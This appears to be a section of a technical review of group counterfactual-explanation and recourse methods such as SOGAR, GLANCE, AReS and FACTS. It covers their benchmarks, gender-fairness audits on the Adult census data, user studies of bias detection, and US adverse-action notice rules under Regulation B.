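GLANCE and GLOBE-CE each have a lower recourse loss than SOGAR in eight of the 12 rows, but their costs are much higher. The contrast is sharpest for XGBoost on Adult, where SOGAR's changes fail for 34% of people and GLANCE's for less than 1%. GLANCE's average cost there is 0.96, so a typical person has to move some feature by 96 percentiles, almost from the bottom of the population to the top. Few people could do that, so the low loss is weak evidence of how many people GLANCE would help in practice.

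Chatzis and colleagues add each method's cost to its loss, which they call invalidity, and rank the methods by the sum. SOGAR has the lowest sum in every row of their table, but they also used this sum to choose which of SOGAR's thousands of summaries to report. The other methods each produced one summary, and most were not designed to minimise the sum. It would have been fairer to compare costs at equal loss, for example by taking the summary on SOGAR's front that fails for the same number of people as GLANCE's and comparing the costs of the two. Chatzis and colleagues plot the whole front beside the other methods for one split of Attrition, but the table, which covers all 12 cases, includes only the chosen point from each front.

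CET doesn't have this disadvantage, because it optimizes the same sum with γ = 1. In all nine cases where CET finished, SOGAR's sum is 0.25 to 0.47 lower. This is good evidence that CET's random search misses much better trees. SOGAR's finer bins probably explain little of the gap, because with five bins per feature its sum for LightGBM on Attrition rose only from 0.37 to 0.39, still well below CET's 0.84.

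The sum of cost and loss is a questionable way to judge a summary. If everyone changed nothing, the cost would be 0 and the loss 100%, so the sum would be 1. On German Credit with XGBoost, GLOBE-CE scores 1.16, which is worse than the score for changing nothing, even though it gets three quarters of the refused applicants approved. Minimising the sum can also mean giving up on a difficult group. If the best shared change for a group has a cost of 0.6 and works for half its members, it adds 1.1 per person, so telling the whole group to change almost nothing gives a better score.

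T-CREx does worse than doing nothing in every case for which the benchmark reports a result, and its changes fail for between 57% and 99% of people. These poor results may come partly from how Chatzis and colleagues turned T-CREx rules into changes. Each rule describes a region rather than a change, and they don't explain how they converted it. If they moved each person to the nearest point of the region, as Bewley and colleagues did to measure distances, many people would have ended up just inside its edge, where approval may be least certain.

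The paper also slightly overstates SOGAR's lead. It claims that SOGAR has the lowest cost on every dataset except Attrition, but T-CREx with the 90% threshold has a lower cost for LightGBM on Adult (0.28 against 0.35). That isn't much of an advantage, because T-CREx's changes fail for 96% of people in that case.

Unlike the AReS experiments, this benchmark included a test of summaries on people who were not used to build them. For LightGBM on Attrition, Chatzis and colleagues tested every summary on the front this way, and each summary's cost and loss moved by a combined distance of only 0.04 on average.

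### Time and the number of groups

GLANCE took 8 to 47 seconds per run, and GLOBE-CE took 6 to 205 seconds. SOGAR took about half a minute on German Credit, three to six minutes on Attrition and Bank, and 13 to 21 minutes on Adult. AReS took up to 39 minutes on German Credit and did not finish on Adult.

SOGAR's times depend on a powerful graphics card. When Chatzis and colleagues ran it on a single processor thread, German Credit took 11 minutes, and Bank and Adult each took over an hour, so SOGAR would also have had dashes in the table. An auditor can stop the search early, but then loses the guarantee of a complete front. After ten seconds, the best sum so far was 12% to 16% higher than the final one on the three smaller datasets. On Adult, the search had found nothing after a minute, but its best sum was within 6% of the final one after 200 seconds.

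An auditor can save more time by asking for fewer groups. For LightGBM on Adult, the results were as follows.

| Questions in a row | Most groups possible | Cost plus loss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.57 | 51 seconds |
| 3 | 8 | 0.52 | 21 minutes |
| 4 | 16 | 0.50 | 4.4 hours |

More groups help, as the CET proposition predicts, but the gains shrink quickly. Four groups already give a lower sum than any of the other methods, and an auditor can remember four changes much more easily than 16. The extra groups may matter more to refused applicants, because moving from four groups to eight cut the recourse loss from 20% to 17%, which means about 570 more approvals among 19,000 people.

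### The CEL benchmark

In July 2026, Furman and colleagues published results for several of these methods in CEL, a software library and benchmark for counterfactual explanations. They tested every method on the same data splits with the same two classifiers, a logistic regression and a neural network, and averaged the results over both. On the Adult dataset, the changes from AReS worked for 17% of people. The changes from GLOBE-CE and GLANCE worked for everyone or nearly everyone on the datasets shown.

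The 17% figure for AReS may not reflect what the method can achieve with its full set of rules. Furman and colleagues describe AReS as a search for one fixed change that suits everyone, whereas Rawal and Lakkaraju's version can contain 20 rules for different groups. If the CEL program gives everybody the same change, the 17% shows only how badly a single change can do.

Furman and colleagues conclude that working group by group prevents the sharp drop in success rates that they saw with AReS. Their results support this only in part. GLANCE still worked for nearly everyone when they ran it with a single group, so grouping can't be the main reason for its success. The single-group version did require larger changes than AReS did when AReS succeeded. This fits the CET proposition that one change can work for everybody if it is large enough, but that such a change is hard to make.

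CEL compares only two methods that form groups, GLANCE and T-CREx. GLANCE worked for far more people, while T-CREx required smaller changes when it worked. Two teams have now found that T-CREx rarely gets people approved, so a mistake by one team is a less likely explanation, though both may have moved people only to the edge of a region. In these tests, GLANCE's shared changes can give people at the margins of a group combinations of features that hardly anyone has, and a refused applicant may find such a combination difficult to reach.

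Furman and Zięba, who co-wrote CEL, also helped to develop PPCEF, which does well among the ten methods for single decisions that the benchmark ranks. They developed none of the methods for groups or whole populations, so they had no such stake in those comparisons. The library contains a version of CET, but the published ranking omits both CET and SOGAR. So far, only SOGAR's own developers have benchmarked it against the other methods.

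## Auditing a model for unequal recourse: two audits of the Adult income data

The Adult dataset, used in some of the benchmarks above, comes from the 1994 US census. Each record gives a person's age, education, occupation, working hours and family situation, and a model predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Nobody in the data applied for anything, but researchers treat a prediction of high income as an approval and one of low income as a refusal, as if a lender had used the model to choose its customers.

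Two teams have audited models trained on the Adult income data for differences in recourse between women and men. One used FACTS (Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups), which compares the sexes within thousands of small subgroups. The other used SOGAR, which compares them across thousands of summaries of everyone the model refused.

### Splitting each subgroup by sex

For the FACTS audit, Kavouras and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 70% of the records and examined its decisions on the other 30%, which included 10,205 refusals. The audit has three steps.

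1. The program looks for combinations of features that at least 1% of the refused women share and at least 1% of the refused men share. Each combination defines a subgroup, and there were 12,880 of them.
2. It collects combinations that are common among approved people and uses them as possible changes. For each subgroup, it keeps only changes to features that the subgroup's description names.
3. It applies every remaining change to the women and the men in the subgroup, counts how many of each the model would then approve, and ranks the subgroups by the difference.

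Because of the restriction in the second step, all members of a subgroup start from the same values, so a given change counts as equally difficult for each of them. If an analyst overestimates how hard it is to change occupation, the error affects women and men equally. The restriction also has a drawback, which appears in the paper's main example.

### Each person's best change, or one change for all

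All the FACTS measures start from the effectiveness of a single change a for a group G:

eff(a, G) = share of G whom the model approves after change a

With a whole list of changes A, there are two ways to define effectiveness. In the individual view, each person takes whichever change suits her best:

E(A, G) = share of G for whom at least one change in A works

In the group view, everybody has to make the same change:

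E(A, G) = the highest eff(a, G) of any change a in A

The paper calls these the micro and macro viewpoints. For the ten loan applicants in the first section, suppose A contains two changes, cutting debt by $4,000 and raising income by $6,000. In the individual view, effectiveness is 100%, because each applicant can pick the change she needs. It is 50% in the group view, because either change alone helps only five people. The individual view suits an auditor who wants to know what refused people could do for themselves, while the group view suits someone who must choose one measure for everyone, such as a training course.

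Some of the measures also use cost. In the table, A(c) is the part of the list that costs at most c, W and M are the women and men in a subgroup, and φ is a success rate that the auditor chooses.

| Measure | The model is fair if | View |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | E(A, W) = E(A, M) | Either |
| Equal choice for recourse | As many changes have eff(a, W) ≥ φ as have eff(a, M) ≥ φ | Group |
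| Equal effectiveness within budget | E(A(c), W) = E(A(c), M) for a chosen c | Either |
| Equal cost of effectiveness | The lowest c with E(A(c), W) ≥ φ equals the lowest c with E(A(c), M) ≥ φ | Either |
| Fair effectiveness-cost trade-off | E(A(c), W) = E(A(c), M) for every c | Either |
| Equal conditional mean recourse | The cheapest working change costs the same on average, among those who have one | Individual |

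The unfairness score is the difference between the two sides. For the trade-off measure, it is the largest difference at any c. The first two measures need no costs, which is useful when people disagree about how hard it is to change jobs. For the others, Kavouras and colleagues set illustrative costs, including 5 for a change of marital status, 4 for a change of occupation and 2 for each step up in working hours.

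### What an infinite score means

The paper's main example is a subgroup of married people who work full time in clerical jobs. Moving to overtime and a managerial job would get 72% of the men approved. The auditor has set φ at 70%, and no change on the list reaches that rate for the women, so the program prints "No recourses for this subgroup" for them and gives the subgroup an unfairness score of infinity.

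The infinite score comes from the equal-cost measure. The paper assigns the men's change a cost of 6, with 4 for the occupation and 2 for the hours. No single change, at any cost, would get 70% of the women approved, so their cost is infinite, and so is the difference. The score would be the same whether the best change for the women worked for 69% of them or for none. The printed result leaves out this percentage, which an auditor would need first.

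Many subgroups can also share an infinite score. With φ at 70%, 301 subgroups tied for most unfair on this measure, and with φ at 30%, 1,673 did, so an auditor cannot use the ranking to decide which of them to look at first.

The subgroup contains only 1.87% of the refused men and 1.80% of the refused women, or about 187 people out of 10,205. Its size is uncertain, because the paper also reports that a narrower version, limited to white people in private companies, contains 3.51% of the refused women. The narrower version cannot contain more women than the full subgroup, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

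The narrower version also shows that the infinite score depends on how the auditor describes the subgroup. Here a single change works for 74.51% of the women: becoming self-employed, working overtime and taking a managerial job. It has a cost of 8, and the lowest-cost change that works for 70% of the men has a cost of 6, so the score is 2. The restriction in the second step probably explains the difference. The narrower description includes the type of employer, so the program can change it. The broader one doesn't, so the program never tries self-employment. "No recourses" therefore means that no change limited to hours, marital status and occupation reaches the threshold, and women in the broader subgroup may well have other routes.

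### Which subgroups deserve a closer look

The same subgroup can rank first on one measure and near the bottom on another. In the narrower clerical subgroup, eight changes work for at least 70% of the men, but only two work for that share of the women. This gap of six is the audit's largest on equal choice. On equal effectiveness, the subgroup ranks 10,063rd, with a difference of 0.0004. Kavouras and colleagues reasonably conclude that the measures capture different kinds of difficulty, but this also means that someone who picks the measure after seeing the results can make this subgroup look like either the worst case or no problem.

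How much more often women are worse off than men also depends on the measure. In the top tenth of subgroups ranked by equal effectiveness, recourse is worse for women in 1,040 and worse for men in 39. When the ranking uses equal cost with φ at 70%, the counts are 37 and 26.

One subgroup with an infinite score against men consists of unmarried white people aged 41 to 50 who do not live with family. Marriage would get 70.49% of the women approved, just over the threshold, and no change gets 70% of the men approved. But on the trade-off measure, the largest gap at any budget is only 0.11. The paper includes a statistical test for this measure. With n women and m men, the model counts as fair if the largest gap is below

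√(−ln(α/2) × (n + m) / (2nm))

where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. With α at 5%, 60 women and 80 men, which is roughly the size of this subgroup, the limit is 0.23. By the paper's own test, then, a subgroup that ties for most unfair on one measure shows no reliable difference.

Salespeople aged 41 to 50 provide stronger evidence. A move into management would get 39.74% of the men approved and 6.94% of the women. The largest gap is 0.32, well above the limit for a subgroup of this size. But even if the model treated women and men exactly alike, a 5% risk of false alarm on each of 12,880 subgroups could produce up to about 640 false alarms on average. An auditor could guard against this by checking the most striking subgroups on records that the search did not use.

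### Refusal rates in the second audit

A comparison of recourse covers only people whom the model has refused, so it doesn't show how often the model refuses each group. Chatzis and colleagues start their SOGAR audit with those refusal rates. They used the LightGBM model from their benchmark and got these results on the training data.

| | People | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9,730 | 8,417 (86.5%) | 1,313 (13.5%) |
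| Men | 19,574 | 10,782 (55.1%) | 8,792 (44.9%) |

They report a disparate impact ratio of 0.64, which is the men's refusal rate divided by the women's, and compare it with the four-fifths threshold, a US employment rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The usual ratio divides approval rates instead, which gives about 0.30 (13.5% for women divided by 44.9% for men).

Both figures are below 0.8, so the warning is still correct, but the disparity is much larger than the paper suggests. With another model, the mistake could hide a disparity completely. If a model refused 95% of women and 90% of men, the ratio of refusals would be 0.95, which looks harmless, although men would be twice as likely as women to be approved.

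Much of the gap in approvals was already in the census data. Among the people in the table, 10.8% of the women and 30.7% of the men actually earned more than $50,000, a ratio of 0.35. The model also correctly identifies a smaller share of the high-income women (79.2%) than of the high-income men (90.4%).

### The gap across 4,142 summaries

SOGAR's exact search returned 4,142 summaries for this model, and no other summary beats any of them on both cost and recourse loss. For each summary, Chatzis and colleagues added the average cost to the average loss, separately for women and men. The sum was higher for women in 96.4% of the summaries. On average it was 0.093 higher, with 0.070 coming from loss and 0.023 from cost. This means that, on average, the prescribed change fails 7 percentage points more often for women than for men, and women have to move about two percentiles further. The results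 were nearly the same on held-out records, where 95.9% of the summaries were worse for women and the average gap was 0.081.

The gap varies a lot from one summary to the next, and a simplified case shows why. Suppose all refused men need to move up 10 percentiles in income and all refused women need to move up 30. There are three sensible options for a summary that must give the same change for men and women.

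| Shared change | Men: cost + loss | Women: cost + loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
| 10 percentiles | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | 1 |
| 30 percentiles | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | 0 |

In every row, women need to change three times as much as men, but only the middle row shows this difference. If nobody changes anything, nobody in either group gets a different decision. A change large enough for the women is also enough for the men, so the summary doesn't show that the men could have changed less.

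In the real audit, the gap also narrows towards both ends of the range. GLANCE and GLOBE-CE each return one summary. On Adult, both summaries are close to the last row, with changes that work for nearly everyone but at a very high cost. Chatzis and colleagues infer that an audit with either method would understate the gap, though they don't report the gap that either method finds. A summary from the middle of the range can also mislead. The results for women and men are nearly the same where the sum of cost and loss is about 0.6, so an auditor who picked one of those summaries could conclude that the model treats both sexes alike.

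The 4,142 summaries behind the 96.4% figure are not independent evidence, because they all describe the same model and the same people, and neighbouring ones may differ in only a few details. Many of them also fail too often for anyone to use. Averaged over all the summaries, the prescribed change fails for 67% of women and 60% of men. Reporting the gap separately for summaries that work for, say, at least 80% of people would be more informative.

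### Whether the gap comes from the model

Chatzis and colleagues are right that a gap across the whole range cannot come from one particular choice between cost and loss. Their conclusion that it must therefore reflect the model's decision boundary doesn't follow, because the summaries themselves can create a gap.

Suppose a summary puts 60 men and 40 women in one group. One change works for all the men but none of the women, and an equally easy one works for all the women but none of the men. SOGAR picks the first because it fails for fewer people. The loss is then 0% for men and 100% for women, although everyone in the group has an equally easy route to approval. Men make up 56% of the people this model refused, so shared changes may often suit them better.

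An auditor could look for the source of the gap by finding the easiest change for each person and comparing how hard those changes are across groups, as in the individual view of FACTS. If the gap disappeared, it would have come from assigning the same changes to many people. If it remained, the model would be the more likely cause, but the gap might still originate in the training data. When a model is trained on data in which few women have high incomes, women may need to make harder changes to get a different decision.

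Chatzis and colleagues warn that SOGAR should not be the only test in an audit, since it can miss bias that depends on complex relations between features and can fail to distinguish bias in the data from bias in the classifier. The FACTS paper describes its method as a guide to subgroups that need closer analysis, and leaves it to an expert to decide which of them the model treats unfairly. It also recommends running the method with different settings and as many of the measures as possible. A model's owner may also be able to distort the explanations an auditor receives, so a small gap does not prove that a model is fair.

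### Changes that people can reach step by step

A third audit of Adult points in the opposite direction. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2025) treats each person in the data as a point and connects two points if the step between them is small and possible. For example, no step may lower a person's age or change their race. A refused person's possible targets are the approved people they can reach by a chain of such steps. By this standard, only 16% of the changes that AReS proposed on Adult were feasible, and 0.24% of those from GLOBE-CE. FACEGroup scores 100% because it considers only feasible changes.

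For each sex, the audit measures the smallest number of targets needed to give every refused person one they can reach, and the farthest any of them must move. Women needed nine targets and men needed 12. The longest distance was 0.93 for women and 1.04 for men, which makes men look worse off.

The two audits measure different things, so this doesn't refute the SOGAR result. The longest distance depends on a single person, and the number of targets depends on how varied a group is. For the nearest three quarters of each sex, the distances were almost the same, at 0.28 for women and 0.30 for men. Fragkathoulas and colleagues also leave out anyone who cannot reach a target. If this excluded more women than men, the audit would make recourse for women look easier than it is.

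Because no step can change a person's race, the map has separate regions that the audit can compare. Among both women and men, the longest distance was in the region for Black people. Those regions also had the largest number of refused people, and the longest distance in a group tends to grow with the group's size, so this result too needs a closer look before anyone attributes it to the model.

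### Building equality into the explanations

Some recent methods try to produce equal recourse instead of only measuring it. CounterFair, an earlier approach described by Fragkathoulas and colleagues, selects a set of shared explanations that balances the effort people must make against fairness between groups. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) turn two of the FACTS measures, equal effectiveness and equal choice, into goals. Their program learns by trial and error, earning rewards when its suggestions get people approved, when they work equally often for each group, when each group has about as many options, and when the changes are small and realistic.

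Ezzeddine and colleagues also want similar people to receive similar advice. In their example, a lender refuses loans to two applicants with comparable finances. One hears that a salary increase of 10,000 would be enough, while the other hears that she needs a co-signer and a better credit score, with no mention of salary. They regard this difference as a sign of bias even if both pieces of advice would work. They report that in tests on three standard datasets, their method achieved fairness between individuals and between groups while keeping the changes small and plausible.

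Such a method changes the advice but leaves the model's decisions the same. In the narrower clerical subgroup, eight changes work for most of the men and two for most of the women. A program could equalise these numbers by finding six more changes for the women, if there are any, or by withholding six from the men. Equalising the size of the changes raises the same problem. If women need to move 30 percentiles and men 10, the same advice can work for both only if it asks the men to move three times as far as necessary.

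Ezzeddine and colleagues intend their method for models that are already fair, where this conflict should be smaller. A refused applicant might then benefit from having more options and a lower chance of getting harder advice than someone in a similar position. An auditor who doesn't yet know whether the model is fair should avoid explanations of this kind, because they could even out the difference she is trying to measure.

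## Can people find bias from a summary? The user studies

In the Adult audits, the researchers interpreted their own results. In practice, someone who did not build the method will often have to read a summary and decide whether the model treats one group worse than another. Two teams have each tested whether people can do this by building a known bias into a classifier, showing people a description of the recourse it offered, and asking them what they noticed.

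### A bail model built from rules

The first test model is the bail model from the first section, which Rawal and Lakkaraju wrote by hand. Under its short set of rules, Caucasian defendants must change one feature and defendants of other races must change two. For instance, where a Caucasian defendant needs a job, a defendant of another race needs a job and property.

The study had 21 online participants. After a short tutorial, each was randomly assigned to see either the AReS summary, set up to show racial groups separately, or the average of the changes computed for individuals in each racial group. Participants were asked whether the model was biased against a particular racial group, with the options "yes", "no" and "hard to determine". Those who saw a bias were also asked to describe it in plain English. Two evaluators independently marked the descriptions right or wrong, and the researchers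 dropped the one response on which they disagreed, which left ten participants for each description.

Nine of the ten people who read the summary saw a bias, and seven described it correctly. Of the ten who read the averages, two saw a bias and neither described it correctly. The other eight chose "hard to determine".

*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* questions whether these differences are statistically significant and whether the study was large enough to detect them. The gap of nine against two is significant. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, a gap that large would arise about 0.5% of the time if both descriptions were equally helpful.

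The cause of the gap is less clear. AReS had recovered the hand-written model exactly, so its readers were in effect looking at the model itself. A reviewer of Rawal and Lakkaraju's paper doubted that the comparison was fair, because the built-in bias closely mirrored the two-level form of an AReS explanation. The other group was reading averages that Rawal and Lakkaraju themselves found incorrect and misleading. The study therefore shows that people can spot a simple bias much more easily in a correct summary than in a wrong one.

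Ley and colleagues call this kind of averaging a notably weak baseline. With accurate individual changes, an analyst could easily have produced a stronger one by counting how many features each person had to change and averaging the counts by race. The averages would have been two for one group and one for the other, revealing the bias without any rules.

### The same test on ordinary models

In response to the reviewer, Rawal and Lakkaraju reported further studies with 36 new participants. This time they used trial and error to introduce racial biases into a three-layer neural network and a logistic regression, neither of which was made of rules. They give the results as percentages, which are consistent with four groups of nine people.

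| Model | Description shown | Saw a bias | Described it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | AReS summary | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Neural network | Averaged changes | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Logistic regression | AReS summary | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Logistic regression | Averaged changes | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

For the neural network, 89% of the people shown the summary saw the bias, against 44% of the other group. But with nine people in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time, and the same is true of the gap in correct descriptions. For logistic regression, equal numbers saw the bias, and the number who described it correctly differed by two.

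The difference between the two models is plausible, because averaging causes less distortion when the model is linear, and the individual changes are probably more accurate too. An auditor of a linear model may therefore gain little from a summary, at least for noticing that a bias exists.

All three models in these studies were biased, so the studies can't show how often a summary leads people to see a bias that isn't there. Someone who suspected every model would have answered the first question correctly each time. A second reviewer asked whether AReS tends to raise false alarms or to miss clear cases. Rawal and Lakkaraju replied that AReS explains models and is not designed specifically to detect bias, and that the study was a proof of concept.

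The participants also had help that an auditor might not have, because the summary already separated people by race and the question asked about race. An auditor who doesn't know which groups to compare has to find that out first.

### Harsher rules for women, higher costs for men

Ley and colleagues recruited 24 people with a background in AI and some knowledge of explanation methods. Half saw explanations from AReS and half from GLOBE-CE. After a tutorial on recourse bias, each person looked at explanations of two models, said whether the rules were biased, and gave reasons.

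Just after the tutorial, Ley and colleagues used a separate question to check whether participants had understood the concepts. Three AReS readers and four GLOBE-CE readers got it wrong. The researchers removed them and then made the groups the same size, leaving eight people in each.

The first model was a decision tree. In this table, each feature change has a cost of 1, and the shares are percentages of the refused men or the refused women.

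| Group | What they must obtain | Cost | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A job and property | 2 | 90% |
| Men | Healthcare | 1 | 10% |
| Women | A job, property and savings | 3 | 10% |
| Women | Healthcare | 1 | 90% |

Without the last column, the model looks worse for women. The healthcare rule is the same for both sexes, and the other rule requires women to have savings as well. But the average costs are

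men: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9

women: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2

The average number of changes is higher for men because only one in ten refused men can use the rule that requires a single change, compared with nine in ten refused women. If half of each group fell under each rule, women would have the higher average, at 2 changes against 1.5 for men. If the men's shares stayed the same, women would have the higher average only if more than 45% of them needed three changes.

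Ley and colleagues describe this tree as having a model bias against women and a recourse bias against men. The model bias is in the conditions the classifier sets. A woman without a job, property or savings has to obtain all three, while a man in the same position needs only a job and property. The recourse bias also depends on who was refused and what they already have. An auditor who wants to know whether the classifier treats similar people alike should look at model bias, and one who wants to know which group must change more to get a different decision should look at recourse bias.

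Both groups of participants saw the same rules, and the only difference was that GLOBE-CE readers also saw the costs and shares. Seven of the eight people in each group reported a bias. All seven in the GLOBE-CE group described it correctly, but none in the AReS group did.

If the study had asked participants only whether there was a bias, the two explanations would have seemed equally good. An auditor who relied on the AReS explanation could have been wrong about which sex the model made recourse harder for.

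The AReS readers could not have worked out the correct answer from the rules alone, though, because the same rules with different shares would have had a different correct answer. The wording may also have misled them, since they were asked whether there was bias "in the presented recourse rules", and those rules are harsher on women. A reader who answered that the rules were biased against women would have been right about the model bias and wrong only about the average cost.

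This part of the study therefore compares two ways of presenting rules, not two algorithms. AReS could print the costs and shares too, and the result is a strong reason to do so. Readers cannot compare groups unless the summary states how many people each rule applies to. Where rules overlap, the useful number is how many people actually receive each one. In the earlier example with 100 refused applicants, 20 people match rule C but only ten receive it. The published German Credit summary has no such numbers, so anyone comparing its rules for foreign workers with those for other men is in the same position as the eight AReS readers.

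### A model whose true costs are known

Ley and colleagues used the second model to test the algorithms themselves. They added an invented group of foreign workers to the HELOC credit data and raised the cost of recourse for that group. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, for which they could calculate the minimum cost of recourse exactly.

GLOBE-CE came close to these true costs. Its readers saw charts of the lowest cost found for each person, the average change in each group, and how the share of people approved rises with cost. Five of the eight saw a bias, and four described it correctly. Of the eight AReS readers, one saw a bias, none described it correctly, and seven found it hard to describe. Ley and colleagues attribute this to AReS finding changes with unnecessarily high costs.

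That explanation is reasonable, but the conditions favoured GLOBE-CE. AReS handles numerical features like HELOC's poorly, and GLOBE-CE's single shared direction suits a linear classifier. Even so, half of the GLOBE-CE readers failed to describe a bias that the researchers had deliberately added. These readers had all worked with AI and passed the check on the concepts, so an auditor without that background might do worse.

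### What eight or ten readers can show

Groups this small can reveal a very large effect. If costs and shares made no difference, a gap as wide as seven correct descriptions to none would arise by chance about 0.14% of the time. On the second model, five readers in one group and one in the other saw the bias, and a gap that wide would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

The success rates are much less certain. Nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, and four out of eight with one from 16% to 84%. An auditor cannot conclude from these studies that nine in ten colleagues would catch a biased model, or use them to choose between two tools whose readers do about equally well.

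The developers of each tool ran the study that tested it, and they chose the models, the competing method and how that method's results were shown. In the first study by the developers of AReS, seven of ten people who read AReS summaries described the bias correctly. In the study by the developers of GLOBE-CE, none of the eight people who read AReS summaries did so for either model.

These results are consistent with each other. In the bail model, every rule requires two changes from one group and one from the other, so the averages are two and one regardless of what share of people each rule applies to. Readers didn't need those shares to compare the groups, but they did for the decision tree. Each team happened to pick a model that suited the explanation it was developing. An independent team would need to test both tools on the same models, including some without bias.

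### A larger test of shared explanations

The largest user study of shared explanations had a different aim and grew out of work with dairy farmers. The farmers often get illness predictions for several similar cows at once, and they wanted explanations that would help them see patterns in the herd. The researchers responded with group counterfactuals, which give similar cases the same target. For example, Tom, Mary and Joe, who work 43, 40 and 22 hours a week, would all have to work 50 hours for the model to predict a high income. Individual explanations might give them targets of 50, 62 and 45.

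*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* reports a test with 207 online participants and a model trained on the Adult data. Participants first predicted the model's decision for 40 people, seeing the correct answer and an explanation after each one. They then predicted its decision for 40 new people without any help. During training, some participants saw individual explanations, some saw group counterfactuals, and the rest saw group counterfactuals with a hint that the person belonged to a set of similar people. Every explanation changed exactly two features, and the changes were similar in size, so the main difference was whether the people being classified shared a target.

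| Explanation in training | Participants | Correct in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 68 | 81.6% |
| Group | 70 | 83.9% |
| Group, with hint | 69 | 83.2% |

The largest gap is 2.3 percentage points, or about one question in 40. The main analysis found no significant difference between the three kinds of explanation. A second test did find a significant upward trend from individual explanations to group explanations to group explanations with a hint, and the paper concludes that group counterfactuals bring "modest but definite improvements". "Definite" is too strong, because the trend test appears to rank the three conditions separately on each of the 40 questions, which treats questions rather than people as the independent observations. The overall averages also don't follow the predicted order, since scores were slightly lower with the hint than without it.

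The study had a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely. The benefit could be larger on a harder task, because participants already got about 80% right during training, which left little room for improvement. They also saw the 40 training cases in random order, so explanations with the same target were often far apart. Accuracy tended to be higher for sets of similar cases that appeared close together, though this comparison covers only eight sets. A recourse summary has an advantage here because it states each shared change once, next to the group it applies to.

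*Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually* (Warren, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) presents the same four researchers' user tests to specialists in case-based reasoning. The 207-person study does not settle whether shared explanations help people find bias, because it tested how well people predict a model's decisions, which is a different skill. Someone could learn to predict every decision of the tree above and still not know which sex faces the higher average cost.

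### Computed scores and human judgment

Many developers evaluate their methods without testing them on readers. Kavouras and colleagues, for example, rank methods by cost and by how many people the changes work for, and call a summary practical if it works for at least 80% of the people refused. They limit the number of changes to keep a summary easy to interpret, but in their main comparison they do not test whether readers interpret it correctly.

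A recent study of individual explanations suggests that computed scores are a poor substitute for asking people. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 online participants to rate 85 explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility, level of detail and how satisfying the explanation was. The researchers then compared these ratings with seven standard scores, including the number of features changed and the total size of the change.

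Across all 85 explanations, six of the seven scores had almost no correlation with the overall rating. The seventh, which measures how much closer the altered data lie to the target class than to any other, had a weak correlation of 0.31. Patterns in one dataset did not carry over to the others. For example, the variety of the changed features correlated with ratings in opposite directions for mushrooms and obesity. Combining scores didn't help much. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, so it may have missed weaker ones, but a score would need a strong relationship with ratings to replace human judgment.

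Asking auditors to rate summaries would not be enough. Seven of the eight people who read the AReS summaries were confident enough to report a bias in the decision tree, but none of them described the recourse bias correctly.

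## The refused loan applicant: what the law requires and what a summary can offer

Unlike the people in those studies, who were judging a model, a refused applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down and what she can do about it. The law helps her much more with the first question than with the second.

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan. The bank's model gives each applicant points for four facts and approves anyone with at least 200 points. She gets 170.

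| Factor | Her situation | Her points | Average of people who just pass | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 1 year | 10 | 40 | 42 |
| Card debt | $7,000, or 70% of her limit | 30 | 55 | 55 |
| Income | $50,000 | 50 | 60 | 85 |
| Credit history | 15 years | 80 | 47 | 60 |
| Total | | 170 | 202 | 242 |

Applicants get one point for every $1,000 of income. They get 45 points if their card debt is at most half their limit, or 60 if it is at most 30%. They get 50 points for five years in a job. The refused applicant's card limit is $10,000, so paying off $4,000 would add 30 points and get her the loan. She would also get it if she earned $30,000 more or stayed in her job for another four years.

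### The letter from an American bank

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, marital status and several other characteristics. Since 1976 it has also given refused applicants the right to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules, calls a refusal an adverse action, so the letter telling an applicant about it is known as an adverse action notice. The bank must notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, the notice must either give the reasons or tell her that she has a right to them.

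Section 1002.9 of the regulation requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. The bank cannot just write that she missed the minimum score or did not meet its internal standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, gives the details in its official *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

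The bank doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The comments allow a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lawful letter to this applicant could therefore list only "length of employment" and "credit card balances". She could guess from it that her debt is too high, but not that paying off $4,000 would be enough.

The bank also has some freedom in choosing the reasons. One method in the comments compares her points on each factor with the average for people at or just above the minimum passing score. Her biggest gaps under this method are 30 points for time in her job and 25 for card debt. Another accepted method compares her with the average for all applicants, which gives gaps of 35 for income, 32 for time in her job and 25 for card debt. If the bank gives the two biggest gaps as the principal reasons, a letter based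 on the first method would mention card debt and a letter based on the second would not, even though paying it down is probably her quickest way to a loan. Neither method searches for a change that would get her approved.

A lender must state its reason for a refusal even if the applicant can do nothing about it. For example, a lender that automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy.

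Other lenders combine a score with a loan officer's judgment. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and the officer then refuses her, the reasons the lender gives her must come from what the officer reviewed. A recourse summary of the classifier would not help her, because it describes the stage she already passed.

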